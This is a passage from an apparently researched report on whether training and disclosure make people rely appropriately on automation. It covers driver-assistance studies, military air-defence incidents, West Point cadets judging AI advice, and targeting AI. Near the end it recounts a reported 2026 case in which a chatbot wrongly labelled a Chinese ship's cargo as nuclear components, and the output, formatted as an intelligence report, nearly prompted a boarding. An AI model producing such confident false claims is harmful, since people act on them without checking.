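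The same researchers tested three ways of teaching 36 middle-aged and older drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping assistance. They randomly assigned 12 drivers to each method. One group read the relevant parts of owner's manuals, and another read an illustrated summary, on a tablet, of when the systems fail and when to take over. The third group practised eight difficult situations in a simulator, such as a car cutting in or fog hiding the lane markings. All the drivers took a quiz before the training, straight after it, and again within a week, after driving for 30 to 40 minutes on real roads.

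The table gives the scores that the researchers' statistical model implies for a middle-aged woman. Age and sex made no significant difference.

| Training and type of question | Before | Straight after | After the road drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, true/false | 64% | 92% | 89% |
| Summary, true/false | 68% | 86% | 89% |
| Simulator, true/false | 64% | 75% | 81% |
| Manual, multiple choice | 17% | 66% | 63% |
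| Summary, multiple choice | 16% | 83% | 76% |
| Simulator, multiple choice | 24% | 64% | 66% |

All three groups learned a lot and remembered most of it a week later. The group given the summary did significantly better than the group given the manual only on the multiple-choice questions, and only straight after the training. Learning from the manual was also easier in the study than it would be at home, where an owner has to find the right pages and want to read them.

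Zhang, Guo and colleagues conclude that the summary led to safer use of the systems, but their measures of use don't show this. On the road, people who had read the summary switched on lane keeping 1.40 times as often as people who had read the manual, and cruise control 1.45 times as often. A system has to go off before a driver can switch it on again, so a high count might come from a driver who sensibly takes over before each difficult stretch or from one who keeps pressing the wrong button. The researchers didn't record whether each decision suited the road conditions at the time, and an experimenter sat in the car to answer questions.

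Feedback seems to help drivers learn facts. In the first of two experiments, Zhang, Kim and Brennan taught 60 drivers about adaptive cruise control, lane keeping assistance and partial automation. The drivers learned what each system did, how to switch it on and off, and where it failed. One group of 20 also answered practice questions with feedback, and another also learned about drivers' failings, such as distraction and excessive trust. The feedback group's score on cruise control rose by 29 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 in the other groups. But the feedback group had started with the lowest score, so it had more room to improve. On partial automation, all three groups gained between 12 and 16 points.

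### Will drivers use the training?

Most drivers seem to learn to use partial automation by trial and error. Greatbatch and colleagues cite a survey of early owners of cars with these systems, in which fewer than half had consulted the manual. Teaching people when they buy a car would miss many drivers, since in about two fifths of the vehicles involved in fatal crashes in the United States, the driver was not the registered owner. Experience doesn't fully replace teaching. Greatbatch and colleagues also cite a study in which drivers' knowledge improved during their first six months with a system, but still fell short of that of drivers who had received brief formal instruction.

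Greatbatch and colleagues tested which lessons people would choose to use. They asked 61 drivers to take an electric Ford on a 107-mile round trip and use its partial automation. A printed flip-book lay on the passenger seat. Thirty of the drivers could also watch a video while parked, and 31 could play six short spoken lessons as they drove. The researchers mentioned the lessons but didn't tell anyone to use them.

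| Training on offer | Drivers who said they used it |
|---|---|
| Spoken lessons while driving | 27 of 31 (87%) |
| Video while parked | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Flip-book | 34 of 61 (56%) |

Recordings from the car broadly confirmed the result for the spoken lessons, showing that 23 of the 31 drivers played all six. But observers who watched the video judged that drivers paid no attention on about a quarter of the occasions when lessons were playing.

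The study didn't test whether any of the lessons worked. Spoken lessons could also distract drivers, so the researchers played them at points on the route where they expected light traffic and no merging vehicles. A carmaker would find it much harder to guarantee those conditions on every road.

The lessons may have affected how much people relied on the car. On the outward journey, drivers who had been offered spoken lessons used partial automation for 74% of the driving time, compared with 55% for those offered the video. On the way back, the gap was smaller (77% against 63%) and no longer significant. Greater use could mean people understood the system better, but it also means they had to supervise it for longer.

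### Trust and attention

Brief lessons seem to have little influence on how much drivers trust a system once they have used it. In a simulator experiment in Japan, 55 people who had never used Level 2 automation each heard a briefing of about five minutes. In the basic version, 20 of them learned that the car could steer and control its speed, and that they had to watch the road and take over if an alert sounded. Another 15 learned how the system's cameras and controls worked and why bad weather could impair them. The other 20 learned mainly about the conditions that limit the system. After a short practice drive, everyone supervised the car for 15 minutes on a simulated motorway, until a vehicle ahead braked too hard for the automation to handle.

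The drivers rated their trust from 0 to 100 at four points:

| Briefing | Before it | After it | After the practice drive | After the main drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 58.5 | 60.0 | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| How the system works | 50.7 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 64.0 |
| The system's limits | 52.3 | 57.5 | 70.3 | 71.8 |

Trust rose over the session in every briefing group, and the differences between groups were not significant. Most of the rise came during the practice drive, when nothing went wrong. Drivers who had been told about the system's limits ended with the highest average trust, even though they had just had to brake because the automation couldn't.

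People whose trust grew more also reported more mind-wandering. The link was weak (a correlation of 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation), and it doesn't show that growing trust made their minds wander. Drivers whose minds wander may notice fewer of the system's small mistakes and trust it more as a result.

As another vehicle cut in, drivers who had been briefed on how the system works spent more time looking at the displays that showed what the automation was doing. The briefings made no significant difference to how well drivers scanned the road and mirrors, or to how much their minds wandered.

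A more slanted introduction can have larger effects. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) describes a German simulator experiment in which Körber and colleagues gave people material designed either to raise or to lower their trust in a Level 3 car. Those who had read the trust-raising material looked away from the road more, reacted more slowly to an emergency and were more likely to crash. The result may not fully apply to cars that require constant watching, because Level 3 drivers are allowed to look away. Both introductions were also one-sided, so a carmaker that replaced a fair description with a warning would probably see a smaller change.

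Overselling a system can also reduce trust in it. Singer and Jenness summarise a 2013 experiment in which Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control. One was accurate, one left out possible problems, and one added problems that didn't exist. The participants then made three simulated drives over six weeks. Their beliefs about what the system could do became more accurate, whichever description they had read. Trust generally grew among those who had read the accurate or the overly pessimistic description, but it fell among those who hadn't been told about the problems, and they finished with the lowest trust. A company that wants lasting trust therefore has a commercial reason to disclose its system's limits.

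But drivers may not remember those limits. In a later study by Beggiato and colleagues, 15 drivers learned about adaptive cruise control and then drove the same real route ten times over two months. Their trust and understanding had mostly settled after the fifth drive, or about 3.5 hours. They tended to forget limits that the training had mentioned but that they never met on the road. Drivers are most likely to forget rare limits, because one that comes up once in 50 hours of driving has only about a 7% chance of appearing in the first 3.5 hours. Planned practice with failures could make such limits more memorable, as it did for the engineering students who ran a simulated life-support system.

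### Does the name of the system matter?

Even drivers who never open the manual will know what the system is called. In AAA's survey *What's In A Name?* (2018), 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. Singer and Jenness cite a later survey in which people were more likely to consider other activities safe while using a system called Autopilot than while using Level 2 systems with other names. Surveys like these measure first impressions, often among people who have never used the system.

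Singer and Jenness gave 90 drivers in the Washington area one of two descriptions of the same Level 2 system, in the same car. One called it "AutonoDrive" and emphasised what it could do and how much work it would save the driver. The other called it "DriveAssist" and emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both contained the same basic safety information. A third of the drivers received their description in a printed guide, a third in a video and a third in a demonstration on the road. They then drove on a freeway for about 35 minutes.

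Nearly everyone understood that they had to pay continuous attention, but the drivers who had heard about AutonoDrive were more confident in the system, including in situations that their training hadn't mentioned. They were also more willing to do distracting or risky things while using it. Global Fleet Management's *ADAS systems inflate automated driving capabilities to users AAA finds* reports that 45% of the AutonoDrive group said the system would make them more comfortable using a handheld phone, compared with 13% of the DriveAssist group.

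Driving the car didn't reliably correct these impressions. Many of the differences between the groups remained after the drive, and in some cases people became more confident that the system could handle situations it couldn't. During a 35-minute drive, a driver often sees the car keep its lane but has few chances to see it meet a situation it can't handle.

The name and the emphasis always changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. People who said they would feel comfortable using a phone also might not actually use one. The main differences that Singer and Jenness report in how people drove came from the form of the training, not from the name or the emphasis.

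California regulators nevertheless concluded that a name can mislead. In 2023, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case against Tesla over the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and over a claim that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case*, the department decided on 16 December 2025 that calling these features "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. It gave Tesla 60 days to act or face a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence.

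Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California, and had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Associated Press' *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) reports that the department decided in February 2026 not to suspend the company's licence. The case was about whether the marketing was misleading, and the department didn't have to show that the names had changed how anyone drove.

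Buyers have had more difficulty suing Tesla as a group. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that a federal appeals court stopped one such suit because there was no proof that the buyers had all seen the same statement about their cars' hardware. The court did not rule on whether the name was misleading.

### Do trained drivers take over when they should?

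Training can improve drivers' knowledge without improving their behaviour. In their second experiment, Zhang, Kim and Brennan divided another 60 drivers into four groups of 15. Two groups learned from videos and two in a real car. In each pair, one group only watched and the other also practised, by answering questions during the video or by driving the car on a closed course.

Everyone then drove in a simulator through nine situations in which a system reached its limits, such as a sharp curve, fog or a construction zone. The researchers had told them to switch the system off when this happened or, for lane keeping, to press a button to show that they had noticed. The table shows how many of these decisions were right, along with each group's average score on a test of knowledge about the three systems.

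| Training | Knowledge before | Knowledge after | Right decisions in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, watching only | 71% | 85% | 71% |
| Video with questions | 76% | 89% | 70% |
| Demonstration in a car | 79% | 93% | 67% |
| Practice in a car | 74% | 89% | 68% |

The group that knew most after the training made the fewest right decisions, and the group that knew least made the most. These differences in decisions were too small to be significant, so knowing more probably didn't make anyone's decisions worse, but there is no sign that it made them better. The drivers who had practised in a car trusted the systems least at the end, with an average score of 52 compared with 58 to 66 in the other groups, but their decisions were no better.

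The situation mattered far more than the training. In heavy traffic, 90% of the drivers did the right thing, but only 17% did when the vehicle in front hid the lane markings. Slow traffic is obviously dangerous, but to recognise the problem with hidden markings, a driver has to remember that the system steers by them and realise that its camera can no longer detect them. Many drivers who could pass a test on that fact apparently didn't apply it while driving.

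The first experiment gave a similar result. Drivers in all three groups made the right decision between 68% and 72% of the time, although the feedback group had learned more about cruise control. That experiment also included situations in which the systems were working properly and drivers should have left them on, but on a curved interstate highway, 42% did not. Some trained drivers were therefore giving up help unnecessarily while others were overlooking real limits, which suggests that they were poor at judging when the systems would work, not just too trusting.

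Every driver in Zhang, Kim and Brennan's study received some training, so the results don't show that training is useless. Untrained drivers might have done worse. The scoring was also strict. A driver who left the system on but watched the road with her hands ready on the wheel would be marked wrong, even though she might be safe on a real road.

The results for response time are equally mixed. In the Japanese experiment, drivers who had learned how the system worked took over in a median of 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for those who had learned about its limits. At 80 km/h, that difference amounts to about 14 metres of travel. Drivers given the basic briefing took a median of 2.7 seconds, which did not differ significantly from either group. All these drivers received an alert to take over, so the experiment does not show whether they would have noticed a failure without one.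 The weather in the simulator was also fine, so drivers who had learned to watch for rain and fog could not use that lesson.

Among drivers who made the right decision in Zhang, Kim and Brennan's second experiment, those who had practised in a real car took an average of 10.0 seconds to respond to the limits of cruise control, while those who had only watched a demonstration in the car took 5.6 seconds. The experiment made many comparisons between small groups, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

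Hands-on training can even make drivers too comfortable. Singer and Jenness had participants drive a stretch of highway known to cause problems for Level 2 systems, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A field test of how marketing and branding emphasis changes usage*. The car unexpectedly handed control back to the driver there. Participants who had seen the system demonstrated on the road were the least likely to respond promptly. They had also spent the most time with their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals, and they rated their training as more useful than the other groups rated theirs.

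A driver can also watch the road as instructed and still fail to act. Victor and colleagues reported test-track experiments at Volvo in 2018. People supervised a very reliable automated car for about half an hour, and then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a large bag. The researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise, and reminders kept people's eyes on the road. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object, many while looking straight at it.

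Victor and colleagues attribute these crashes to what drivers expected. After the car had handled everything for half an hour, some drivers seem to have assumed that it would handle the object too. If so, another reminder to watch the road would not have helped, because they were already watching it. They needed to realise, within a few seconds, that this was one of the cases they had been warned about. Cameras that check where a driver is looking couldn't have detected the problem.

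Other research that Zhang, Kim and Brennan review gives some hope. Boelhouwer and colleagues found that owner's manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over. But in a study by Koustanaï and colleagues, people who practised with a collision-warning system in a simulator understood it better and drove more safely than people who had read a manual. Drivers using that system still steer and brake themselves, though, so they don't face the task of staying alert while the car does both.

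### Is there evidence from real crashes?

None of these training studies compared the crash records of trained and untrained drivers, so they can't show whether training prevents crashes. Zhang, Kim and Brennan call for more research on how training relates to safe driving in the real world.

All the crashes they recorded happened in the simulator, where the 60 drivers in their second experiment had 28 collisions in 540 tests. Twelve of these were on a sharp curve, mostly because drivers hadn't anticipated the bend or didn't realise that cruise control wouldn't slow down enough for it. All 60 drivers had just completed the training, half of them in a real car, where they met similar situations. The simulator may have contributed to the crashes, since people can take a bend less carefully when they can't be hurt. There was again no untrained group to compare them with.

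Crash investigations can show that a driver relied too much on a system, but they can't show that training would have prevented the crash. Singer and Jenness cite a 2017 report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US crash investigator, which named over-reliance on the automation as a factor in a fatal crash. One of the board's members worried that drivers might conclude from the name "Autopilot" that they didn't need to pay attention. But if a driver didn't watch the road, investigators can't tell from that alone whether he didn't know he had to or knew and ignored it.

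Zhang, Guo and colleagues cite a US government analysis in which cars with lane keeping assistance were 24% less likely to be in a fatal crash after leaving the road than similar cars without it. This figure measures the benefit of having the technology, regardless of what drivers knew about it, so it doesn't show whether teaching drivers makes them safer. Lane keeping assistance also only corrects a driver who drifts, whereas partial automation takes over the steering for long stretches.

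A trial that measured crashes would have to be very large because crashes are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that 0.4% of drivers crash each year while using partial automation, and that a course halves this to 0.2%. Researchers would need to follow nearly 12,000 drivers in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the course prevented only a tenth of these crashes, they would need about 370,000 in each group. Experiments with 36 or 90 people are far too small to detect such effects, so they measure something other than crashes.

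Carmakers could test whether lessons make drivers safer by offering one to a random half of new customers, then using the cars' own records to compare how often the two groups take over late or brake hard. These events are much more common than crashes, although researchers would still have to establish how well they predict crashes. Comparing drivers who chose to take a course with those who didn't would be cheaper but less reliable, since careful drivers are probably more willing to take one.

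The comparison would also need to account for how much people use the system. Suppose a lesson makes drivers 20% less likely to miss a failure, but also leads them to use partial automation 34% more, the difference between Greatbatch and colleagues' two groups on the outward journey. They would miss about 7% more failures in total (0.80 × 1.34 = 1.07), even though they supervised the system better on each mile they used it. Whether they had more crashes overall would depend on how safely they drove with it off.

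## Does military training lead to better-calibrated use of AI?

Armed forces have more control over how people use automated systems than carmakers do. They can make training compulsory, test people before letting them operate a system, and write the rules for when to use it. If training can produce well-calibrated users, military units are among the most likely places to find them. In the main experiment on this question, future US Army officers followed fewer wrong suggestions from an AI than civilians did, but the experiment can't show that their training caused the difference.

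### Patriot, AEGIS and the Vincennes

The US Army's Patriot system and the US Navy's AEGIS system track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to intercept them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services have used them. Both systems can work at several levels of automation. At the lowest level, an operator examines each radar track and labels it friendly, unknown or hostile. At a middle level, the system picks out the threats and the operator decides whether to fire. At the highest level, the system fires by itself unless someone stops it.

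Army guidance from 2002 made the highest level of automation Patriot's default, partly because crews have very little time to react to a ballistic missile. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The default can't fully explain that year's friendly-fire incidents, because in some of them Patriot was working at the middle level and an operator confirmed the decision to engage a track that the system had misidentified.

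According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), investigations found that the operators had complied with the system's classifications even though they had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect. Like a general disclosure, the faulty displays gave them a reason to be warier of everything the system reported, but didn't show them which track was friendly. The operators also had very little time to work out what to do instead.

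The crews were trained, but the training may have taught them the wrong habits. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite criticism that it relied on rote drills instead of practice in judgement. They conclude that this training, the automatic default and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War together taught operators to react quickly and trust the system without question. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a series of human and technical failures and also faulted Patriot's protocols, displays and software. Better training might have prevented the shootings, but nobody can separate its contribution from that of the other failures.

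The Navy left more of the work to people. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft by radio might be malfunctioning, but it also told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they couldn't get the correct reply. People taught to doubt a system still need to know what to assume instead, and here a wrong assumption could get people killed.

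In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship the year before. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, AEGIS correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

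It isn't clear that the crew distrusted AEGIS. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the crew rejected the system's output, and they cite the case as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. The 2024 account also treats the case as one of bias against automation, but it reports that the crew didn't seem to recognise the information. It concludes that users under stress can either misinterpret a system's output or fail to trust it appropriately. A sailor who misreads a display under extreme stress hasn't decided to overrule it, and teaching him how reliable AEGIS is wouldn't help him read it.

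These cases show that fatal errors can follow from favouring either the machine's judgement or people's. They can't show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer, because the crews faced different threats and a fair comparison would have to include all the aircraft that each system and its operators identified correctly. The 1991 manual is also weak evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned, because it appeared three years after the disaster.

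### Identifying aircraft with advice

Horowitz and Kahn studied these two kinds of error in a 2022 survey experiment, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Russia and China. Only city dwellers took part in Russia and China.

Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. They could still see enough to work out the answer in the five easier rounds, but not in some of the harder ones.

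In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a suggestion from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and then chose whether to change their answer. In about one round in nine, they received no suggestion. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still being tested and trained. They randomly varied the adviser, its description and whether the suggestion was right.

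The researchers also combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index of AI background. Over-reliance did not fall steadily as this background grew. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. If they are right, a short course could make some beginners more likely to follow an AI's errors. However, the survey only compared different people and didn't train anyone. It also included very few people with good factual knowledge of AI, as only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the knowledge questions correctly.

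This pattern seems to conflict with the claim in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that people with moderate AI literacy have the best-calibrated trust, but the two may be compatible because "moderate" on one scale could be "low" on another.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who train to become Army officers. They invited all 529 cadets taking a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

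The researchers measured over-reliance by counting how often people switched to a wrong AI suggestion in the easier rounds. They defined algorithm aversion as failing to follow a correct suggestion.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong suggestion | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow a right suggestion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

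Cadets switched to wrong suggestions less than half as often as civilians, a significant difference. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they failed to follow right ones. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude that whatever makes cadets less prone to automation bias doesn't seem to make them more willing to accept good advice.

The same paper also gives much higher rates of over-reliance, of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%). These come from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences in age, sex, AI background, beliefs about AI and scores in the practice rounds. But the adjustment isn't the main reason the rates are higher. The regression includes only rounds in which the AI was wrong, whereas the percentages in the table seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. About half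 of that advice was wrong, so restricting the count to wrong advice roughly doubles the rates:

20 ÷ 258 = 7.8% for cadets

143 ÷ 796 = 18.0% for civilians

The same correction shows that the count for algorithm aversion almost certainly includes cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. If half of the suggestions were right, cadets "did not follow" 229 of about 258 correct suggestions, or 89%. They can't have disagreed with that many, because they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, and even guessing would have produced the right answer about half the time.

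Suppose that people's first answers in these rounds were as accurate as in practice, where civilians got 52% right. The published counts would then imply roughly the following for every 100 suggestions of each kind:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: first answer was right | 77 | 52 |
| Of these, switched to the wrong answer | 8 (10%) | 18 (35%) |
| AI right: first answer was wrong | 23 | 48 |
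| Of these, switched to the right answer | 11 (48%) | 10 (21%) |

By this estimate, cadets were better than civilians at both accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice. The estimate is very rough, because the timed rounds were harder than the practice rounds and the last row could change a lot depending on the exact split between right and wrong advice. But it shows that the two groups may not have been equally averse to good advice, despite their similar rates of 44.4% and 45.1%.

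Cadets also responded more than civilians to how the adviser was described. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as well tested and 4.6% when its testing was described as unfinished. Civilians changed theirs in 11.7% and 11.4% of rounds. The difference between the two descriptions was significant for cadets, but the rates themselves are uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives overall switching rates about twice as high for both groups.

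That is a sensible response to a general disclosure, but it couldn't make the cadets more accurate here, because the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The response isn't unique to soldiers, since participants in the full survey of 9,000 people also switched significantly more often when the adviser was well tested.

### Was it the training?

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and in the 2024–25 academic year it chose "The Human and the Machine" as its theme. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that this teaching, together with training in high-stakes decisions, may explain the results. They acknowledge that they can't prove this, because every cadet received the training and they didn't measure how much AI teaching each one had received.

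The two groups also differed in many other ways. The civilians came from nine countries, and 57% were women, compared with 28% of the cadets. More of the cadets were studying science or engineering (59%, compared with 36%). West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

The three years between the surveys also matter, because many more people had seen chatbots make mistakes by 2025 than in 2022. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin reply that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that most people still know little about AI. The first point is true, but the experiment measured how people respond to an AI's advice, which could have changed even if their ability to identify aircraft had not.

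The cadets' skill at the task may explain more than their knowledge of AI does. In practice, civilians did barely better than chance, so many of them had little basis for rejecting a wrong suggestion. Cadets who could recognise the aircraft could tell when a suggestion was wrong. West Point may have given them that skill, but it would have come from learning about aircraft or following instructions carefully, and a course on AI wouldn't reproduce it.

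The regression adjusts for practice scores to rule this out. Those scores did not significantly predict over-reliance, but five two-choice questions are a poor measure of skill. Luck alone would produce about 80% of the variation in the civilians' scores, so the adjustment probably removed little of the real difference in ability.

AI background didn't significantly predict over-reliance either. If learning about AI had protected the cadets, people with more AI background should have followed fewer wrong suggestions. However, the index of AI background may measure the wrong kind of knowledge. It includes having used a translation app and having heard about AI in the news, but doesn't test whether someone knows how to check an AI's answer, so it could miss what a good course teaches. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that general familiarity with AI is enough to prevent over-reliance.

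General attitudes to AI would not have revealed the difference between the groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in AI was 0.61 among cadets and 0.59 among civilians. Their answers to individual questions differed more. Civilians who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 points. Cadets were also more excited about AI and more likely to consider it dangerous.

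The experiment measured only commission errors, although omission errors, such as missing an incoming missile, matter just as much in air defence. The cadets couldn't make omission errors because they couldn't change their answers in the rounds without advice. Protection against one kind of error may not extend to the other, since Bahner and colleagues' engineering students learned to catch missed alarms but not false diagnoses.

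Press coverage made the case for training sound stronger than it is. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* presents the suggested explanation as the finding. It also attributes the wrong suggestions to a "chatbot", though participants in the experiment didn't converse with one. Horowitz, one of the researchers, was more careful. He told Defense One that the study suggested training to reduce automation bias "could be effective" and that cadets' training probably isn't representative of the wider military.

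West Point could fairly easily test the effect of its teaching by randomly choosing which classes study AI in the first half of the year and which in the second, then giving every cadet the aircraft task in between. Both groups would have gone through the same selection and military training, and would have the same year's experience of chatbots.

### Aviators and drone operators

Experienced military users don't always adjust their reliance to how accurate a system is. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) studied 17 US Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. In a simulator, each aviator had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to automation, or accept a prompt to do so when their performance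 slipped. The automation was 90% reliable in half of the five-minute trials and 70% reliable in the rest.

The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered even 70% reliability good enough when they had so much to do. That could have been a sensible judgement, because aviators who used the automation more also scored higher, by about one point for every additional 10% of the time that it was on.

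Ranes and colleagues asked the aviators about their general tendency to trust automation beforehand and their trust in this system after each trial. Neither measure predicted how much they used it. Their use depended much more on the task. They handed over resource management in 87% of trials and tracking in 75%, but communications and system monitoring in little more than a third. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busier.

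With only 17 people, though, the study could easily have missed a real link between aviators' general trust and their use of the automation. The correlation would have had to reach about 0.48 to be significant. The study also had no untrained group and didn't measure how often aviators caught the automation's errors.

An earlier Army experiment also had difficulty changing how much people trusted a system. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, by Wilson, Long and colleagues, 22 drone operators used a simulated aid that alerted them to possible targets, and they had to check whether each target was really there. The aid was 90% accurate for one group and 70% accurate for the other. The researchers hoped this would produce a clear difference in trust, but it did not. Again, the sample was too small to rule out an effect.

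Military operators can also rely on automation too little. Wilson and colleagues give the example of Army operators who land the Shadow drone by hand instead of using its highly reliable automatic landing, even though landing by hand involves a complicated checklist and more opportunities for mistakes. They don't say how common this is.

Professionally trained users may know enough to spot an error but fail to use that knowledge. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. When an automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that wasn't on fire, 75% did so, even though the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

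### AI in targeting

Armed forces increasingly use AI to help choose targets. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to identify possible targets. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran to bring information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

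These figures measure speed and staffing, not how often people catch the system's mistakes. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a declaration that calls for training people to understand the limits of military AI. But operators can apply that training only if their orders leave them time to check the system's output.

Israel has used a system called Lavender in Gaza to search for suspected combatants and recommend targets, and the dispute over it shows how much depends on those orders. Jovchevski and colleagues cite evidence that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target. They argue that if analysts had no time to check, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the early reports about decisions in seconds were probably incorrect. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders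 had agreed to accept. On either account, teaching the analysts to be more sceptical would have changed little, because someone else had set the pace or the standard of proof.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

A reported case from 2026 shows how an AI error can reach people who don't know AI was involved. On 18 September, CNN reported, citing four anonymous sources, that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a flawed intelligence report (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

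Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the fullest summary. During the war with Iran that spring, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, then circulated the report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the mistake and called off the operation.

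Much of this remains unconfirmed. According to The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo*, neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the original intelligence came from, responded to CNN.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Aircraft were in the air and a boarding party was preparing | Unnamed sources |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One unnamed source; CNN couldn't establish what the cargo was |
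| Similar errors had happened before | Unnamed sources |
| The chatbot was a commercial product or a government one | CNN couldn't establish which |
| The Pentagon wants to give AI tools to about three million staff | A strategy that the Defense Secretary announced in January 2026 |

If the account is accurate, the analyst made a commission error by accepting the chatbot's conclusion. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as formatted like any other intelligence report, and the commanders treated it as accurate and acted on it. They apparently didn't know that a chatbot had supplied the central claim, so they could have completed an excellent course on chatbots and still not have applied it.

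Thorne argues in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* that everyone who relies on AI output should be able to see where it came from, and that someone should check it against independent sources before anyone acts on it. With a label, the commanders would at least have known which report to question, although people do not always respond to labels on AI-made content. Checking the report against other sources would have been more direct, and a closer look at it reportedly stopped the operation.

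CNN's sources also said that the military has no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that intelligence experts CNN quoted said different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. An analyst who has learned to check one tool might therefore not know how to check another.

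None of these accounts mentions whether the analyst had any training in AI or saw a warning that the chatbot could be wrong, so the case can't count as a failure of training or of disclosure. It does show that an informed analyst would have needed to be cautious before the AI's answer came to look like an official report.

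## How much of the safety burden should rest on informed users?

The analyst who asked a chatbot about the Chinese ship might have doubted its answer if they had known more about chatbots. The military could also have barred chatbots from that kind of work, or required someone to check each report against other sources before anyone acted on it. People who study AI errors disagree about whether to rely mainly on informing users, redesigning systems or changing how organisations work.

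### Training, design or organisation

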